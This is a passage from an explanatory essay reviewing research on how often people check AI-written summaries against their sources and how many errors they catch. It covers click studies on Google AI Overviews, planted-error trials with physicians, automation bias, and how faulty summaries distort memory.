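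If the loss were 6,000 minutes, the expected benefit of checking would be 60 minutes, twice the time it takes. But if the loss falls on the engineers who have to repair a bridge damaged by heavy lorries, the councillor would spend 30 minutes to save someone else 60, and would have no private reason to do so apart from a sense of duty or the fear of blame. Either might motivate the councillor to check, but neither depends on this calculation.

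*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how easily such a loss escapes notice. Two imaginary analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief, which contains two wrong figures. One corrects them and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. Measured by time, the second analyst appears more productive, because the timing stops before anyone finds the mistakes in that analyst's brief.

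The rule applies to a particular check, and a quicker one may pay where half an hour would not. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error that is there within *V* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute therefore adds less than the one before. Some checking is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds *κ* ÷ (*L* − *R*), where *R* is the time needed to correct an error once found. With *κ* at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *L* at 600, that threshold is about 0.85%. At an error rate of 2%, the best check lasts just over four minutes and finds an error 58% of the time.

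Five minutes may be a reasonable average for finding a wrong figure that the reader can look up, but finding a missing fact could take much longer. If that took an hour on average, the threshold in the same model would rise to about 10%, and at an error rate of 2% no search for omissions, however short, would be worthwhile. Someone applying the model sensibly could therefore look up the figures in every summary and never look for omissions.

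### When errors become rare

A better summariser lowers *p*, and so lowers the benefit of checking. If the reader would bear the whole loss of 6,000 minutes, a half-hour check that catches half of all serious errors is worthwhile only when more than 1% of summaries contain one. If that rate falls from 1.1% to 0.9%, the reader stops checking, and the share of summaries with an uncaught serious error rises from 0.55% to 0.9%.

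The improvement has led to more uncaught errors, but the reader is still better off because the expected time lost to checking and errors together has fallen from 63 minutes per summary to 54. When other people bear the loss from errors, they are worse off, because they suffer from the extra errors and gain nothing from the half-hours the reader saves.

The chance of catching an error may fall too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. If so, both *p* and *d* shrink as the system improves, and the benefit of checking falls faster than the error rate.

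Paying people to check summaries runs into the same problem. Suppose a firm pays a reviewer for each summary that turns out to be correct. The reviewer can approve everything unread and still earn the money whenever the model was right. Checking carefully earns more only when the model was wrong, so if errors become ten times rarer, the firm must pay ten times as much per correct summary to keep the same effort worthwhile. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this holds generally when pay rises in proportion to accuracy: the payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's error rate. Under more elaborate rules that still base pay only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain effort may grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as errors disappear.

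Their work builds on a result by Bastani and Cachon. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, this result means an organisation could rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps supervisors attentive. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had modelled a similar trade-off between an AI's accuracy and the effort of the people working with it.

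This assumes that people know the error rate, and usually they don't. A few months of good summaries are weaker evidence than they seem. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. Underestimating the error rate also loses more time than overestimating it. In the model, a reader who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes of work per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once the extra errors are counted. A reader who believes they are ten times more common than they are loses only seven minutes.

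Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the real one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the correct rate. The reviewer was a model with explicit instructions about costs, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave.

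Yin and colleagues propose that employers keep human reviewers attentive by deliberately inserting errors into a small share of the tasks and paying a bonus for each one a reviewer corrects. The reward for careful checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, even if the model makes few of its own. The planted errors must look like the model's, or reviewers will learn to spot them and check less carefully for the rest. A council could arrange this for staff who check summaries all day, but it would not help a councillor reading one summary alone.

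## How often readers open the source

If checking a source often takes more effort than it saves, we would expect readers to open few sources. The best evidence comes from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google began putting on its results pages in 2024. They link to some of their sources, so researchers can count how often people follow the links. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of American adults said they read such summaries.

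### Clicks on search pages

Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. They came from a panel recruited to be representative and had agreed to install tracking software. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined what they did immediately after each of 91,121 visits to a Google results page. About 18% of their searches produced a summary. Half of the summaries had 67 words or fewer, according to Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025).

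On search pages with a summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On search pages without a summary, they clicked a result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% figure is approximate. The tracking software recorded which pages people visited but not what Google had shown them, so the researchers repeated the searches in April and used those results instead. They collected only the first three links in each summary, which would make the figure too low. But they also counted any click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as a click on the summary, which would make it too high.

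A bigger weakness of the comparison between 8% and 15% is that the searches with AI summaries differed from those without. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a question may want a short answer, while someone who types "BBC" wants a website. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they say their data cannot show cause. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* also points out that pages without an AI summary may have answered the question through older features, such as extracts from websites. Google called Pew's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative, according to MediaPost's *Google hits back at Pew report*.

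A randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoids most of these problems. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. For 396 of them, chosen at random, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The rest had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and many of them dropped out. Over two weeks, the first two groups made 70,132 searches, and more than 95% of the people in them noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

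| | Summaries left in place | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered a summary** | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per 100 searches | 38 | 61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per 100 searches | 63 | 66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

About 42% of searches triggered a summary. In those searches, people who could see the summary made 38% fewer organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside sites) than people whose extension removed it, and were 33% more likely to make none. In searches without a summary, the small differences between the groups were not statistically significant, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the drop. Nearly all of the drop came from searches with the summary at the top of the page.

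In a revised version of the paper, the two effects are 39.8% and 34.5%. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, the researchers also swapped the groups after two weeks, and clicks fell among people who began to see summaries and rose among those who stopped seeing them. The losses were mainly in searches for information, and there was no measurable change when people were looking for a particular website or something to buy.

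The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so the results may not hold for phones. Click rates also depend on how researchers count clicks. When summaries were shown, participants clicked through to an outside site in 28% of the searches that triggered a summary. Pew found a click on a result or a cited source in only about 9% of visits, probably in part because it counted only the next thing a person did after each visit.

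In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries drew about 8% of clicks. Interviewed by Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen described this share as higher than Pew's, but Pew's 1% is a share of visits. As a share of clicks, it would be about 11%, so the two studies roughly agree. Most people who leave a page with a summary go somewhere other than the sources it cites.

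### What a missing click means

Even with the summaries hidden, 54% of the searches that would have triggered one led to no outside click. Showing the summaries raised that to 72%, so in roughly 18 searches out of 100 the summary seems to have replaced a visit to a website. The summaries don't explain the other 54, so Pew's 1% does not mean that the remaining 99% accepted the summary without question.

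Readers often don't open the source because the summary has told them enough. Someone who wants to know when a film came out loses little if the year is wrong, so by the rule for when checking is worthwhile, they are right to move on. Others already know the answer. A reader who half remembers an actor's name and recognises it in the summary has, in a way, checked the summary against memory.

Readers may also check a summary elsewhere. Pew treated a browsing session as over once someone left the browser for five seconds, so a person who picked up the phone to ask a doctor would have been counted as ending the session. Around two-thirds of all searches in the study, with or without a summary, led to another Google page or to a site that was not in the results, and some of those moves may have been checks.

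Neither the experiment nor Pew's study measures how often people check a summary against its source, because people also click for other reasons. In the experiment, people whose summaries were hidden had to open a website to learn much at all, so many of the extra clicks in that group were ordinary reading. The experiment therefore shows that summaries replace some reading of sources.

### What people say they do

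Surveys can ask about motives, but people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. The 34% is far above the 1% of visits in Pew's data. The questions differ, since a person who would click one link in a test answer might still ignore most links in a normal week, but it would be unwise to treat the survey as a record of behaviour.

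Frequent users seemed to click less. About a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month said they would stop at the answer, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Perhaps habit makes people less careful, as Reeves suggests, or perhaps people who are easily satisfied with AI answers use them more. AOP has a reason to stress the low figures, because its members lose income when readers don't click.

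*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, found that 4% of respondents in 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. Among those who did, 42% said they always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists.

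In the same survey, 51% of chatbot users who click through to sources said they wanted more detail. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% wanted to verify facts and 43% wanted to find out about the source, which are the motives closest to checking. People could evidently give more than one reason. Users of search engines and social media mentioned verification less often, so chatbot users may be somewhat warier, or may at least know that they should be.

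Asking people for their reasons assumes that they know them. A conjoint experiment avoids this assumption by having participants make choices about examples that differ in several features at once. Because the researchers combine the features at random, they can work out how much each one affects the choice. For example, researchers could show councillors many summaries of bridge reports, varying whether each has a warning that AI makes mistakes, a link to the report or a strange weight limit. If the councillors choose to check 40% of the summaries with the warning and 40% of those without it, the warning makes no difference on average, whatever they say about it.

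Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, ran an experiment with 1,417 people in Germany, using AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections. The answers varied in topic, accuracy, cited sources and whether they carried a disclaimer advising people to verify them. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. The answer's content did affect that choice, and people were more likely to verify information they already doubted. Highly credible sources made people less likely to verify, regardless of how much they trusted those sources.

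The Ipsos survey reported in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) found a partly similar pattern. Of people who completely trusted a cited source, 32% said they would stop at the AI's answer, but almost half of those who trusted a source at least somewhat said they would click a link. Both findings can be right if people open a trusted source to read more rather than to check the AI's answer for mistakes.

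The German participants only had to say what they would verify, without actually verifying it, so the experiment is better evidence about what prompts a check than about how often people make one. If people check only what they already doubt, a plausible error such as a 28-tonne limit on Mill Lane bridge is among the least likely to prompt a check, and a link to the inspector's report could make the councillor feel that checking is unnecessary.

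### Documents at work

Staff who read a summary of a report, contract or case file have more reason to check the source than people reading a summary on a search page, because more is usually at stake at work and they may have to answer for mistakes. But the sources are usually longer. Somebody can compare a 67-word answer with a web page in a minute or two, while a case file may take a day to read.

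At work, leaving the source unopened is also more likely to mean that the reader hasn't checked the summary. A reader can check the year of a film on many websites, but the inspector's weight limit may be written down only in the inspector's report. If the councillor neither opens the report nor asks someone who has read it, the councillor hasn't checked the limit. Pew's 1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people open the documents behind workplace summaries, and the true rate could easily be many times higher.

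*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) provides the closest look at people using summaries of individual documents. In this think-aloud study, 16 academic researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, used tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot for half an hour on tasks from their own research, saying what they were thinking as they worked. They did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

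Four of them asked for summaries of papers. They checked selected points when they knew the paper, often because something clashed with what they remembered. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, partly because they thought the tools were good at summarising. Checking matters more for unfamiliar papers, because people who don't know a paper are the least able to spot a mistake from the summary alone.

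Six of the 16 participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. One suspected that a quotation was invented, looked it up and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant decided that the quotation was correct and did not check the next two. Another noticed that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 but let it pass because "it amounts to the same thing".

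Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. That could be a sensible way to save effort, but the sessions lasted only an hour, so we don't know whether they checked later. Participants may also have been more careful than usual because they were describing their work to an observer. The study shows how people decide whether to check, but with 16 participants and four summarising tasks, it is too small to establish how often they do.

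*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed usage logs from Asta, an AI tool that writes research reports with links to the papers it cites. The odds that someone would follow a link were 47% higher when the request described a complex situation. People were also slightly more likely to click when a language model had rated the report as high quality, though this relationship was very weak. If doubt were the main reason for clicking, one might expect more clicks on reports rated as low quality.

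Doctors opened their sources fairly often in a study by Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*. Twenty-nine doctors each reviewed the records of three patients with complicated histories, using a tool that combined summaries with links to the original notes. The records ranged from 997 to 3,050 pages. Reviews took about 24 minutes on average, and doctors opened an average of 8.3 notes and 2.9 of the links per review.

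The conditions favoured careful reading. The doctors worked in a test session without interruptions or a time limit, and had to write a summary and a care plan for each patient, which would have led many of them to look up details in the notes. Doctors in a busy clinic might open fewer notes. A physician had written most of the summaries, and doctors might open more notes if they knew that the summaries came from an AI. The logs also don't show whether a doctor opened a note to check a statement or to look for something the summary did not cover.

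Doctors who open fewer notes are not necessarily making a mistake. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* pilot-tested AI summaries of heart failure patients' records, with details linked to the original notes, and found that physicians who relied on the summaries often finished sooner and were no less accurate. However, a pilot provides little evidence about rare errors, which doctors would miss if they made a habit of not checking the notes.

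## What people catch when they compare a summary with its source

The councillor may check the summary against the inspector's report and still miss an error. To find out how often people notice errors, researchers need to know which errors a text contained before anyone reviewed it. They can compare a model's drafts with the versions that people approved, or they can run a planted-error study, in which they insert errors into a text and count how many of them reviewers catch.

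### Discharge papers for children

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive discharge documents based on either standard templates or drafts by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. A clinician reviewed and signed each AI draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

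Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 additions that had no support in the child's record (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although all the drafts came from one department.

Readers can miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation even when they check the source. Many medical abbreviations have several meanings. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. Suppose the bridge inspector had written "N support: n/a", meaning "not accessed", and the summary expanded it to "not applicable". A councillor who checked the report would find the right support and letters that fit, and would probably move on. An invented repair deadline would probably be easier to catch, because nothing in the report matches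 it.

That may be why the clinicians did so much worse on abbreviations, though they may also have noticed some wrong expansions and left them uncorrected because the errors seemed unimportant. The councillor may not catch unsupported additions as well as the clinicians did. A clinician who has just treated a child already knows that nobody booked a specialist appointment, but the councillor would have to read the whole report to be sure it doesn't set a repair deadline.

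The errors left in the final records seem to have done little harm. None of the 117 final records meant for physicians had a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential. Families' understanding of the child's care also matched the record about equally well in the two groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). But 58 AI-drafted documents are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If 5% of such documents contained one, a sample of 58 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none.

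### Why edits are a poor measure

A hospital manager who knew only that clinicians had edited 83% of the drafts might conclude that they were reviewing carefully. Yet 20 of the 44 errors in those two categories were still there afterwards. The manager needs a different figure:

**Catch rate** = errors that reviewers remove ÷ errors in the draft

The number of edits doesn't show how many errors a draft contained or how many the clinician caught. A clinician can rewrite three clumsy sentences and leave a wrong diagnosis in place, and a perfect draft needs no edits. Yesil recommends comparing unedited drafts with the final records. This would show what people changed, but someone would also have to check both versions against the patient's record to find out what they should have changed.

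Some edits make a document worse. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases. Judges scored the notes for completeness from 1 to 5. The physicians' own notes averaged 4.03, a model's drafts averaged 4.34, and drafts that physicians had edited averaged 4.23. The loss from editing is small, and the physicians may have been cutting details they thought unnecessary, but anyone who judged the quality of their review by the number of edits would have counted those cuts as signs of diligence.

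### Planted errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives the main results. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the 18 drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the error was still there.

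On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one of the 20 addressed all four. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians missed each error, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

About 67% of the erroneous drafts still contained their error when sent. Physicians sent about 40% unedited, so they edited about 27% without correcting the error. By this rough estimate, nearly half of the 60% they edited were still wrong.

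Reviewing a drafted reply to a patient is similar to checking a summary, because the reviewer compares a fluent draft with what somebody else wrote. These reviewers were experts and knew that an AI had written the drafts. Afterwards, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

### Are omissions harder to spot?

Many researchers think omissions are harder to catch than factual errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes, gives the usual reason: the reviewer has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present. The amount of searching a long source requires also suggests that omissions are harder to catch. Yet Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in the planted-error study caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. LLM judges are far worse at catching omissions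 than factual errors.

The study was too small to settle whether omissions are harder to catch than factual errors. It used only four errors, so the results depend heavily on which four the researchers chose. If two were factual errors and two were omissions, each catch rate would come from 40 decisions, and the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 20 percentage points. Even if omissions were considerably harder to catch, the study could have produced the same results.

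The sources may also have been so short that omissions were easy to notice. A patient's message might have ten sentences, and a physician has to read all of them to answer it. The physician has already read the missing fact and only has to realise that it matters.

The task also makes omissions easier to notice, because physicians answer patients every day and know what a good answer contains. If a patient mentions chest pain and the draft doesn't say when to seek urgent care, a physician can notice the omission without going back to the message. The councillor doesn't have the same knowledge of what a bridge inspection should cover.

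Biro and colleagues did not vary the length of the source or the reviewers' familiarity with the task, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Fox and colleagues themselves treat the comparison as only indicative.

The doctors' comments that Kahl and colleagues collected can't settle the question either, because they include only the omissions that doctors noticed. Planting errors avoids this problem. It also lets researchers define in advance what counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues point out that the published audits of scribes left this to each reviewer's own threshold.

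There is little evidence that people find omissions harder to catch than other errors in short, familiar documents. The common claim that omissions are harder to catch is probably right for long or unfamiliar documents, but it rests more on reasoning about how people search for them than on measured catch rates.

### One bad sentence among good ones

Zhang and colleagues found in *Averaging Bias* that people who label summaries for research sometimes approve one containing a sentence the source doesn't support.

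A five-sentence summary of the bridge report might be wrong only in its last sentence, which gives an 80-tonne limit. If each supported sentence scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0, the strict rule gives the summary the lowest of the five scores, which is 0. The average is 0.8, which looks like a pass.

People's verdicts on whole summaries should follow the lowest sentence score if they apply the strict rule, and the average if they go by an overall impression. The table shows how closely each number matched the existing labels across about 22,000 summaries, using sentence scores from Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the study's five models. The last two columns cover summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. A person re-checked the flagged sentences against the source for up to 25 of these summaries from each collection.

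| Collection | Correlation of labels with lowest score | Correlation of labels with average | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence all five models flagged | Re-checked sentences found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

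The average does better in every row, though two of the other models gave the opposite result for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. Small gaps don't prove that the labels are sound, because in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed the average.

The models' own mistakes could produce a similar pattern, since a single false alarm lowers the lowest score to 0 but barely changes the average. To test this, the researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the human labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. All five models made few enough mistakes to rule out this explanation under the researchers' mathematical test.

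It is less clear that reviewers were averaging. If they apply the strict rule but notice each bad sentence only half the time, they will reject 50% of the summaries with one bad sentence and 87.5% of those with three. Their verdicts will then resemble averaging, even though no reviewer thought a mostly correct summary was good enough. In either case, an error is most likely to pass when the rest of the summary is correct.

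The re-check is more direct evidence. It confirmed several kinds of error, including invented content, swapped names, overstatements and remarks credited to the wrong person. But the checker examined only sentences that the models had already flagged, which may have encouraged agreement.

HaluEval is also weaker evidence about human reviewers than it appears from its row. Its "faithful" summaries are the highlights that news sites published with their own articles, and its makers assumed these highlights were accurate. Without HaluEval, the re-check still confirmed most of the flagged sentences (37 of 51).

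The same thing seems to happen within sentences. When the researchers split sentences from two further collections into separate claims, people's labels again followed the average, and people had passed some sentences that contained an unsupported claim. For example, they might pass "Mill Lane bridge has corroded bearings and an 80-tonne weight limit" because the source supports the first half, even if it doesn't support the weight limit.

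### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Some volunteers had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. Volunteers without the aid monitored better. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted visible instruments that were always correct.

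Both failures can also happen when people read summaries. A councillor may not look for a weight limit because the summary doesn't mention one, or may accept the summary's figure of 80 tonnes even with the inspector's report open at the page that gives the limit as 18.

The planted-error study can't show how many errors the physicians missed because they trusted the automated drafts. Although 90% of them found the drafts trustworthy, no comparison group reviewed the same drafts under a colleague's name, so we don't know how many errors they would have missed anyway. The annotators in the averaging study were told to look for mistakes and still missed some. Part of the problem is that comparing two texts closely is hard and dull, whoever wrote them.

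A warning that the summary comes from an AI might help a reader who trusts the machine too much, but it would do little for someone who is already trying to check every sentence and is losing concentration.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers may also become worse at finding errors as errors become less common. The best-known evidence comes from a picture-search experiment, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which volunteers looked for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

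People who seldom find anything get quicker to answer "nothing here", which is one reason they miss rare errors. Some of these misses come from haste. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last answer, people largely stopped missing rare targets more often than common ones. Someone approving summaries can usually go back too, but only if they notice the mistake in time.

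People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, but they don't necessarily miss more of them. In 1,000 pictures, missing 7% of 500 tools means 35 misses, while missing 30% of 10 tools means three. A more accurate summariser could therefore lower its reviewers' catch rate even as fewer errors reached readers.

A catch rate measured in an experiment may be too high for ordinary work, where errors may be rarer. Four of the 18 drafts that the physicians reviewed (22%) contained errors. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, about one sentence in 68 contained a hallucination. Someone reviewing the output of a better system might go weeks without seeing a serious error, and could well catch less than the third of errors that those physicians caught. Nobody has shown this for summaries, and reading a document differs from scanning a picture, so the size of any drop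 is unknown.

### What gets through

Reviewers are best at catching errors that look wrong. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often replaces a word with one that sounds similar, which can leave a sentence that makes no sense. The doctor who dictated the note also knows what it was supposed to say, although a faulty draft can distort even the memory of someone who was there.

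Reviewers are next most likely to catch additions with no basis in the source, at least when they know the case. The clinicians in the children's emergency department removed most of these additions.

Errors that stay close to the source are harder to catch. In Shemtob and colleagues' study of simulated patient records, one GPT-4 summary mentioned a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medicine "due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but according to the record this was because the patient was tolerating the medicine well. The blood test that would have shown worsening control had not yet been done. A rater caught the error by going back to the full record, but someone who checked only whether the dose had increased would have missed it.

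## What a faulty summary does to memory and judgement

Suppose the inspector, who ought to be the best person to catch an error in a summary of the bridge report, reads one weeks after the visit, on the way to a council meeting. The summary wrongly gives the weight limit as 28 tonnes. The inspector might spot the mistake, or might believe the figure and repeat it to the council.

The councillor never read the report, so has no memory of it for a faulty summary to distort. The relevant effect is how much the summary changes the councillor's opinion or decision.

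Researchers have studied both kinds of reader, but not all of their experiments can show the effect of an error. That requires comparing people who read a faulty summary with people who read an accurate one. Comparing people who read a faulty summary with people who read the source, or no summary, measures the combined effect of the error and the rest of the summary.

### The misinformation effect

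The inspector might experience what psychologists call the misinformation effect. People who encounter misleading information after an event often report it as their own memory, as Loftus, Sutton and colleagues explain in *The history of an idea*. The usual explanation is that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and can include details they picked up later.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) recounts two classic experiments. In 1974, Loftus and Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when asked about cars "smashing" into each other than when asked about cars "hitting" each other. A week later, those asked about "smashing" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the films showed none.

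In 1978, Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. Some of the 1,242 participants then received misleading information that described a stop sign as a yield sign (the American "give way"), or the reverse. These people did worse on later memory tests. The misleading information had more effect when they received it just before the test than immediately after the slides, so a faulty summary may do more harm if an inspector reads it on the way to a meeting.

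### The missing collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) adapted the 1978 experiment to AI summaries in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They used two animated clips of about 25 seconds each. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The only important difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other has a yield sign.

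First, the researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, with no speculation. Nineteen of the summaries left out the collision. In one of the 20, the pedestrian never entered the road. According to SmarterArticles, each summary contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and 60% of them added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details.

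Whether an omission matters usually depends on the reader, but hardly anyone who wants a summary of an accident can do without the accident.

The source was a video, though, so these figures are weak evidence about summaries of documents. A model has to work out what a video shows before it can decide what to keep, and it may have failed at the first step. Models generally receive a video as a series of still frames, and the impact may have fallen between two of them. This is a guess, and it is not a complete explanation, because the pedestrian's fall and walk to the driver would last longer than the impact and so be less likely to fall between frames. Twenty summaries of two nearly identical clips are also not enough to give an error rate for video. The researchers acknowledge that the small number of summaries and the single prompt limit how far their results apply.

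In the second part of the study, 331 people watched one of the clips, and 328 of them passed the attention checks. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the clip and took a memory test with 12 two-choice questions. The key question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Of the people whose summary matched the clip, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign.

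Misled participants had not simply forgotten the clip. On a question about whether it was day or night, accuracy was 96.6%. But on the sign itself they did no better than people who had never seen the clip and were guessing. (If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the 44.8% is roughly eight points, so it isn't clearly worse than guessing either.)

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had, but this made no difference. People who trusted AI less or were more familiar with it were not protected either, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

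The two halves of the study are less closely connected than they seem. The models' most striking error was an omission, but the memory test used a contradiction. The researchers created it by replacing sentences about the sign in the AI-written summaries with AI-written text that described the other sign. A summary that left out the collision might have affected people's memories much less, since few people who have watched a car hit someone would forget it because a text didn't mention it. The experiment did not test this.

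### How much of the gap is the error's fault

The gap between the two groups is 38.8 percentage points. Everyone in the experiment read a summary, so nobody knows how many people would have remembered the sign without one, or how much of the gap the error caused.

The gap shows only that about 39 people in every 100 gave an answer that depended on which summary they had read. If all 39 would have remembered the sign correctly without a summary, the misleading version lowered accuracy by 39 points and the accurate version didn't raise it. If all 39 had forgotten the sign or never noticed it, about half would have guessed correctly without a summary, so the misleading version lowered accuracy by about 19 points and the accurate version raised it by the same amount. The error probably lowered accuracy by somewhere between 19 and 39 points, which is a large effect even at the lower end.

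The same uncertainty affects the claim that the summaries rewrote people's memories, because they may have done so for some participants and only filled a gap for others. A different test could help separate the two. If people who saw a stop sign and read about a yield sign had to choose between a stop sign and a "no entry" sign, anyone whose original memory had survived should still pick the stop sign. The distinction makes little difference to a council listening to the inspector, because the figure is wrong either way, but it matters more to someone who hopes to recover the right answer by questioning the inspector.

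### When the source is a text

Two experiments with written sources more closely resemble reading a document summary. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in such a report could distort what people remembered and how they saw the incident. Two safeguards, one of which was actively reviewing the report, gave what Spearing and colleagues describe as partial protection. In many real cases, readers would have to check the report against their memory, which the error has already damaged.

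The other experiment gave a weaker result for summaries. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, the participants were split at random into five groups of 36:

- One group did nothing further.
- Two groups read an AI-written summary of the article, which was accurate for one group and contained false details for the other.
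- Two groups discussed the article with a chatbot, which was honest with one group and slipped false details into the conversation with the other.

Everyone then answered 15 questions, each about whether a particular point had been in the article. Ten of the points had been there and five were false. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported remembering the most false points and the fewest true ones.

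The paper's abstract also states that the misleading summary increased false memories. But Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was slight and not statistically significant. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is poor evidence on whether misleading summaries do harm.

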